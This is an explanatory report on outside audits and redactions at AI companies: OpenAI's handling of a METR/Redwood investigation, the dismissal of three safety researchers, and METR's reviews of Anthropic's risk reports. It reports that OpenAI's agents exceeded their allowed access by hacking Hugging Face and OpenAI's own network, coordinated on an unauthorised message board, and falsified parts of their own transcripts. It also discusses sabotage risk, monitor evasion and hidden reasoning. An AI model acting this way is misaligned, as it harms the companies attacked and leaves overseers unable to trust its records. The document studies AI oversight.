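Altman's outside investments show why a later director might want more than the summary. The old board had worried about how little it knew of them, and the new board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy along with the review. According to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests*, the problem persisted, and Altman recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors. The summary does not mention his investments, so a reader cannot tell whether the board adopted the new policy in response to a finding or simply as good practice.

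The people who had complained lost the most from this arrangement. Toner and McCauley had to argue in public against findings they could not read, and Sutskever and Murati could not correct any mistakes the lawyers had made about their evidence. WilmerHale could have told each of them privately which of their claims it had examined and what it had concluded. OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably have objected that this would put the privilege at risk, but the company had already accepted some of that risk by publishing conclusions that supported its chief executive.

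On the day it published the summary, OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, but did not say what callers would be told afterwards.

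## METR's investigation at OpenAI and the dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI handled an outside investigation in the summer of 2026 very differently from the WilmerHale review. Two research organisations examined how OpenAI's AI systems came to attack another company and published 91 pages of findings. Five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three employees, including one who describes himself as its main technical contact with the investigators.

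In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. On 20 July it traced the attack to its own tests, and it disclosed this the next day.

On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the dangers of advanced AI, would assess how the models had behaved. It promised that the two groups would publish the terms of their engagement along with their findings.

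### Seven questions and eighteen days

OpenAI commissioned the investigation and set most of its limits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the two organisations agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

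The day before the agreement, METR had published a post on what an investigation of this kind could cover. The seven questions left out three of the post's topics, so the investigators could not ask whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

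OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software service that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is roughly right in practice because nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later.

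These limits make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out much of what went wrong at OpenAI. Agents had been communicating without permission since May, and from 13 to 19 July they were breaking into OpenAI's own network.

The limits also excluded the employees who first noticed something. OpenAI disclosed in its own 37-page technical report that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. In early July agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

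OpenAI has not disclosed whether the team that saw the message board in May warned anyone or, if so, what response it got. METR and Redwood could not find out because their investigation did not cover May or OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its process.

### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked for METR as a contractor. They had planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

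METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators could use these credits only to analyse the evidence, so the credits were more like borrowed equipment than a fee. Many of the agents' records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the team had to leave most of the reading to AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR warned that it would have been hard to tell if the model was misleading the investigators.

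The extra visits greatly improved the investigation. During the planned visit in July, OpenAI selected and supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. The investigators wrote in their first report that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete these records were.

On 3 August the investigators asked for a much broader set of transcripts, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted the offer, explaining that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. The investigators then tested a sample of the agents' messages and found that their existing transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then used a simple search, similar to one the investigators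 had proposed, to collect about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen.

With the fuller records, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually had. They also learned that a name they had taken for a project phase belonged to one of the agents. A report based on the two planned days would have missed the falsification and repeated the mistake about the name.

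The final report still shows signs of haste. The team ran several searches but didn't have time to read much of what the searches returned, and it could no longer recall some of the searches from the first visit. It also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers as well.

The investigators also had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's systems. They had to request each set of records, so they depended on OpenAI's researchers to explain what records existed and how they had been compiled. METR described these researchers as forthcoming and thanked them for making time in a busy period.

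### Six versions for OpenAI and one for the public

An appendix to the METR report gives the dates on which drafts and comments went back and forth in August.

| August 2026 | What the investigators sent | What OpenAI sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First report | |
| 2 | Revised report | First round of feedback |
| 7 | Expanded report, after the second visit | |
| 12 | | Feedback, redactions and an invitation to return |
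| 13 | Revised report | |
| 19 | Expanded report, after the third visit | |
| 20 | | Feedback and redactions |
| 21 | Revised report | |
| 24 | | Redactions and final edits |
| 26 | Public report | Its own technical report, published at the same time |

OpenAI therefore saw six versions before publication. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, although OpenAI acknowledged that their work had informed its analysis.

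The agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The clearest effect was on quotations from the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a task. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim extracts, though METR does not specify which of the six versions it means. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 extracts to protect its intellectual property.

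The investigators chose the thirty they thought most important and paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets. They left out at least one extract because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. The agents wrote in a clipped shorthand that is easy to misread, and a reader who has only the paraphrase can't dispute METR's interpretation of what an agent intended. This matters much less for the counts of agents and messages, which don't depend on the quotations.

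It is hard to judge from outside whether another 70 short extracts would have helped a competitor. OpenAI had already let three outsiders read more than a thousand complete transcripts, so it evidently worried more about publication than about access.

OpenAI also removed some figures, parts of agents' names and some technical explanations, and the report usually marks where. The first page states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The consultants at the Countess of Chester received no such statement with their copy.

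The redaction statement covers only what OpenAI took out. After OpenAI's feedback, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They admitted that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims.

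This admission is unusually frank, and it gives readers good reason to suspect that the wording is gentler than it would otherwise have been. But they cannot tell which passages were affected, because no earlier version is public. The Baker Panel, by contrast, had sole control of its final text and, as a temporary body, did not need BP to invite it back.

The agreed limits left some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims unchecked. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to test it.

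### Who read the private versions

No published source shows who inside OpenAI received any of the six versions. METR wrote only that it submitted them to the company. Someone with authority over intellectual property must have read them closely enough to redact them, and the researchers who repeated METR's test presumably read at least part of the 7 August report.

OpenAI's directors may or may not have read the private report. OpenAI described its investigation and repairs as "subject to review" through the board's Safety and Security Committee and the executives' internal Safety Advisory Group, but a committee can review an investigation from slides. Managers at Texas City used slides to brief their superiors on the Telos findings. Reading the report itself would matter if OpenAI's directors wanted to know how the agents had reasoned, because it contained over three times as many of the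 agents' own words.

There is also no sign that ordinary staff received more than the public did. They were still better off than the workers who answered BP's survey, because they could read 91 pages on the day of publication. The team that noticed the message board in May could learn from those pages what had developed from similar activity by July, but not why nobody had acted on the early signs.

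### Senator Blumenthal's questions

On 9 September Richard Blumenthal, a US senator, sent Sam Altman questions about the incident and asked for answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit", citing The New York Times, and had provided data on only one week. He asked why the period was so short, whether OpenAI had refused any request for information, and whether the investigators had received complete logs for the whole operation.

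Blumenthal had reason to think the period was too short. After the report came out, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". METR and Redwood could not test that claim because the agreement excluded the question of a broader pattern.

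METR's appendix answers part of his question about refusals. OpenAI did not provide the broader set of records when first asked, but the investigators had told the company that the request was optional, and it later supplied most of what they needed. This looks more like a company short of time than one determined to hide the week in question, but it doesn't explain why other weeks were off limits.

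Blumenthal used the letter to argue for his own bill, which would make independent audits mandatory, so he had a reason to stress the weaknesses of a voluntary audit. His most useful questions for OpenAI's staff were when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, what part it played in overseeing the work with outside auditors, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. If OpenAI has answered him, the reply does not appear to be public.

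METR viewed the arrangement much more favourably. It argued that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". It noted that OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the limits on how fast the team could analyse them. METR also wanted companies to face fewer disincentives to sharing information about such incidents voluntarily.

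METR's case is strongest if the alternative was no outside investigation. That was a real possibility because METR had no power to demand entry, and the public would then have had only OpenAI's report. But the investigation also set a precedent, which the next company with an embarrassing incident could cite to claim the right to choose the dates and edit the text.

Some people at OpenAI had also disagreed about the scope before the work began. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to ensure outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI then put him on the team that worked with METR.

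### The search for a leak

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the report's source.

Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had been making a related argument inside OpenAI. They wanted the company to keep its models' reasoning readable so that people could notice when an agent was planning something it shouldn't. METR's investigation had relied on records of this kind of reasoning. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known 2025 paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author.

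In September, security staff called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the messages he and his colleagues had exchanged with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set the messages to delete automatically.

Greenblatt had two roles that summer, which complicates the dispute. He was one of the three people investigating the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had good reason to talk to him. He had also drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid less readable designs, and Balesni was promoting a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. A company could reasonably want to keep discussions of an audit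 separate from discussions of its unreleased designs, but it would have to explain the boundary to its employees.

Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. METR has since hired him, so it apparently did not share OpenAI's suspicion. But METR may know no more about the evidence than anyone else outside OpenAI.

OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company told them in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

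### What the researchers say OpenAI told them

Korbak published his account on 8 October, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces it. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He later told the Journal that the company had also objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels".

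OpenAI similarly told Balesni in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies doing.

The reason given to Wang was different. In a statement quoted by Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, she wrote that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but nobody did, and her phone combined the two inboxes. She says when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

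The three also wrote a letter to OpenAI's leadership and made it public on 8 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists the recipients as board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts.

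The fired researchers denied being the source for The Information. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Those board members and executives would know whether this was true, but none appears to have publicly confirmed or denied it.

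In the letter, they also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to share the letter widely within the company. The blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes these passages.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI replied on 9 October with a statement from its research leaders. They wrote that an internal investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had also uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter about monitoring, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

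The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company was no more specific than this. Later in October, a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself. OpenAI has also used the phrase "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

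OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns, while Korbak says the company told him that the problem was how he talked to METR. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI might have tolerated his many public criticisms and still dismissed him for giving an auditor something it wanted to keep secret. The main disagreement is over whether he and Balesni shared more than OpenAI had authorised.

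The disappearing messages are not conclusive evidence either way. They would be useful to someone leaking secrets, but Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and many careful people do use them. Some of the evidence no longer exists because of them, which makes it harder to clear the researchers if they are innocent or to prove OpenAI's case if they are not.

The timing of the dismissals fits retaliation and a genuine leak inquiry about equally well. OpenAI dismissed three prominent internal advocates of readable reasoning on the same day, within a month of releasing a model it had described as less monitorable, which gives some support to the researchers. But the leak to The Information was about the same subject, and any search for its source would naturally have started with the people who knew the subject best and talked to outsiders most often.

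### What OpenAI has not disclosed

By late October OpenAI had not said what information the three had supposedly mishandled or what policy they had broken. It also had not said whether it thought they were behind the story in The Information, or what the breach of trust beyond their letter was. If it did not object to Wang's access to the email account, it is unclear what it did object to.

OpenAI explained that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That justifies saying little to the press, especially since a detailed accusation could hurt the three researchers in future jobs, but it doesn't justify withholding the details from the researchers themselves. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them. OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against a written explanation because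 it could become evidence in a lawsuit. The company may also want to protect its methods for tracing leaks.

OpenAI may also have learned caution from an earlier case. In April 2024 it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi points out that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he was supposed to have done wrong, which made the company look worse when he repeated it.

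Most outside commentators believed the researchers, according to thezvi, who nevertheless accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons it cannot share. Understanding AI points out that OpenAI's denial tells the remaining staff very little, because a company that had dismissed people for raising safety concerns would have a strong incentive to deny it. Staff would learn more from a specific account of the offence, even one that left out the secrets involved.

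### Talking to the next auditors

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it had not done so by late October. Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access. In October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, so control over publication remained an issue for the contracts still under negotiation.

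The effect on staff is harder to measure, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's employees. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will not dare to tell auditors what is really happening. Both have an interest in saying so. Still, an engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR will probably be more careful in the next interview, whatever protection whistleblower law might offer.

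That would weaken an investigation like the one in August more than a further cut in the number of quotations would. METR and Redwood could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on its staff to explain how they had assembled the records. An employee can answer such a question accurately without mentioning a folder that nobody asked about.

Clear rules would help, and Korbak is still asking for them. OpenAI says its policies were already clear, but it does not seem to have published the ones that apply to auditors. Korbak's successor knows from the spokeswoman's remarks that Signal is not an approved channel, but Korbak also talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack, and the company has not said whether anything he wrote there was part of the problem.

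## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic lets METR read its risk reports before cutting anything from the public versions. METR then publishes its opinion of the reports and often of the cuts. In its early reviews, METR found that the cuts made little difference. In November 2026, after studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

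A risk report is a company's argument about its own models. An employee who thinks the report understates a danger may want to see the unredacted version and anything the outside reviewer wrote about it. Anthropic has had different rules for the two documents.

### Rules on circulation

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's set of rules for catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2, which the company adopted in October 2024, specified who would receive its assessments of a model's dangerous capabilities. Before executives went ahead with a model, they had to send the assessment, along with any internal and outside feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Ordinary staff and the public would get summaries, while a smaller group of staff would get a minimally redacted version so that they could point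 out technical problems. The US government would get only a notice, and only if a model needed more than the basic level of protection.

The promise to staff covered only what Anthropic itself had written. Outside feedback went to the board and the trust, so an employee could have read a summary of the company's case without learning what outsiders thought of it.

Version 3 followed in February 2026 and introduced regular risk reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists what they should contain, including threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. It quotes Anthropic as promising only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of the reports, which doesn't guarantee that an outsider will examine any particular one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may also request a review, though it had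 not done so by the August 2026 report, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Version 2 also let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. Anthropic had to investigate, correct any breach it confirmed and keep a record. The officer had to update the board regularly on serious cases. A separate internal policy would protect people from retaliation and let reports about the officer's own conduct go to a director.

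This process is better suited to reporting broken commitments than weak reasoning. An employee could report that the company had skipped a required test. It would be harder to report that a risk report was overconfident, because overconfidence may not break any rule. It would also be harder to report that a risk report had no outside review, because a company that has said only that it is working towards such review has not clearly broken a commitment.

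### The pilot in October 2025

METR's first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that helped to bring about a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. No rule required the report, and Anthropic (2025) described the reviews of it as a pilot of a possible future accountability process.

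On 20 August 2025 a small team at METR received a draft showing the proposed redactions and the replacement text. The team also received internal test data and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, differences between model generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred.

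Anthropic had asked for a public opinion on these cuts, so METR considered how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against society's, and whether any of them affected METR's own disagreements with the report. METR accepted all the cuts. Only two mattered to its assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from Opus 4's predecessor to Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR asked for a summary of this material, and Anthropic added a note to the public report that METR had seen it. The report still omitted the numbers, but readers could tell what kind of information was missing.

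Anthropic also reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement before publication. The company made no changes, and METR wrote that the process had not altered its conclusions or tone. METR could not make the same statement about its investigation at OpenAI the following summer.

Anthropic revised its report substantially. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published review lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of the objections. The changes improved the report, but readers of the final version could not see how the company had argued before METR objected.

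### What staff could check in the pilot

At the start of the pilot, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that METR knew about every unusual feature that could make the model more capable. The answers remain confidential, but METR disclosed that one was probably wrong.

Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written chain of thought. Such pressure is a concern because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

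An engineer who had worked on the training might have caught this mistake at once. METR had asked Anthropic to share the completed checklist with employees so they could review the company's answers. METR's review does not record whether Anthropic did so.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had managed one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence. The two checks also conflict, because once everybody can read the answers, nobody is left for a blind interview. METR could avoid this by doing the interviews first.

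METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Outside auditors rarely ask this. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or safeguards. This reply was narrower than the question. For example, it would not cover a researcher who had told a manager that a test was badly designed, because that is a concern but not a report of a breach. If the reply was accurate, nobody had made a formal complaint that METR could have addressed in its findings.

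Two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, read the unredacted report and criticised it in the internal review, which Anthropic published alongside METR's. But they were specialists assigned to review it, which is different from giving any worried colleague the chance to comment.

### Five redactions in March 2026

In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report after receiving METR's comments, so on 12 March METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. It recommended the review of the earlier version because that was the report as METR had first received it. An appendix explains the differences. Readers can therefore see which objections led to changes, which they could not do in the pilot.

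Anthropic removed five passages from the public text, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and the label on the fifth should also have mentioned operational security. Accurate labels matter because readers who can't see a passage have only the label to judge it by. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm. Otherwise, it agreed that disclosure would have harmed the company without telling the public much about the risk. The removed material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

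The count of five excludes anything Anthropic never put in the report. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers changed METR's mind. METR did not review whether the facts in these answers belonged in the report, but it published several of them.

Anthropic had reported a high score for Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can slip a suspicious side task past a monitor, but told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Anthropic also disclosed privately that a scan for training environments that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of its environments. Its staff had done a basic check of the ones the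 scan missed. Readers could learn more about the report's weak points from METR's review than from the report itself.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. It said it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It was also unimpressed by the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities, a small survey of Anthropic employees.

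### The staff survey in the February report

Anthropic's first full risk report, from February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded on 8 May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The report's staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions. The report also did not consider that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

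METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The person who left the question blank might have noticed this if Anthropic had circulated the results before publishing them.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because by then it had its own test results and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. But based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who learned only that METR agreed would have missed the more useful finding, that Anthropic had reached its conclusion on poor evidence.

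The argument in the report's section on automated R&D relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had never published, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey itself. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Redaction was a minor issue in this section, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked for comments on any specific redactions. Elsewhere in the February report, Anthropic had removed a whole appendix, which the table of contents lists only as "[Appendix redacted]".

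### The August report in two versions

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unusual check the company made before publication. Anthropic gave one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, called the draft candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record".

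Anthropic published the criticisms. The model's review also acknowledged the obvious conflict of interest in a Claude model assessing Anthropic's view of Claude models. Such a review costs little and can find omissions across far more files than one person could read, but it can't find what nobody wrote down. Employees can find those omissions, and since Anthropic was willing to publish a model's criticisms of its redactions, it could publish employees' criticisms too.

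The report's most disputed claim was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that, by then, the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) What readers learned about the threshold depended on which text they had.

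| Text | Who could read it | What it contained on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August 2026, public version | Anyone | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Risk report, August 2026, private version | METR and some people at Anthropic | A central estimate just below 2, probably too high, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
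| METR's review of the report, 5 November | Anyone | One leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 |
| METR's separate assessment, 5 November | Anyone | A factor of about 2 by October, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is the source for the wording of the two August versions. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by the Associated Press in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

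The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, since Anthropic's central estimate was below two and it believed the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But the sentence made the question sound settled, when the private version had treated it as open. Learning that Anthropic was unsure whether it had crossed its own threshold would not have helped a competitor train a better model. The public needed to know about that doubt more than most of the technical detail, because crossing the threshold was supposed to coincide with stronger precautions.

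### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked on the separate assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of its access. METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. It also interviewed key staff about 15 times, excluding particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

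METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR was free to publish its high-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's summary in German and includes the resulting redaction statement.

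METR told readers of this review that most of the best evidence was missing. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four companies, opens with nearly the opposite statement, that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing. A table in the public version of the review lists the main types of evidence and shows which of them METR could discuss. METR added that the table or notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had ordered it to remove.

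Anthropic even removed the detailed description of the data that METR had seen, so the list of its access is itself a summary.

Enough remained to support the main finding that, on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmark scores, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's technical document for a recent model had given a factor of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The public gained from this figure because, as thezvi points out, anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

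METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic removed more of the material on the other two questions from the public version. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number, according to Rodriguez. It also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning shortages of data, computing power or new ideas that might slow progress. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its view had changed several times as more detailed information came in. The public version doesn't show what changed METR's view or in which direction.

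thezvi takes METR to be implying that the public argument is only the part it was allowed to make, and that a stronger case lies behind it. That may be right, but the redaction statement gives a reason for caution. In the uncutnews.ch text, METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. The missing pages might persuade a sceptic, or they might show that METR's estimate depended on judgement calls that other experts would make differently. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for a question this important.

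### The case for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a public statement on the redactions by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that concerned METR. He thought the company had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

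This is a better reason than BP or the Countess of Chester had. If rapid progress is dangerous, instructions for speeding it up are dangerous too, whoever owns them. The reason is also convenient, because the information that would most help a rival is usually what a company would keep secret for profit anyway. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. McCandlish did not try to separate the safety motive from the commercial one, and an outsider can't.

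Anthropic let METR publish an estimate that put the company at about its own threshold, and a finding that the company's August report had understated the acceleration. This is the strongest evidence that Anthropic was not simply protecting itself, because a company that wanted only to look good would have removed those passages first. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not on the assessment team, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, in a comment that thezvi quotes.

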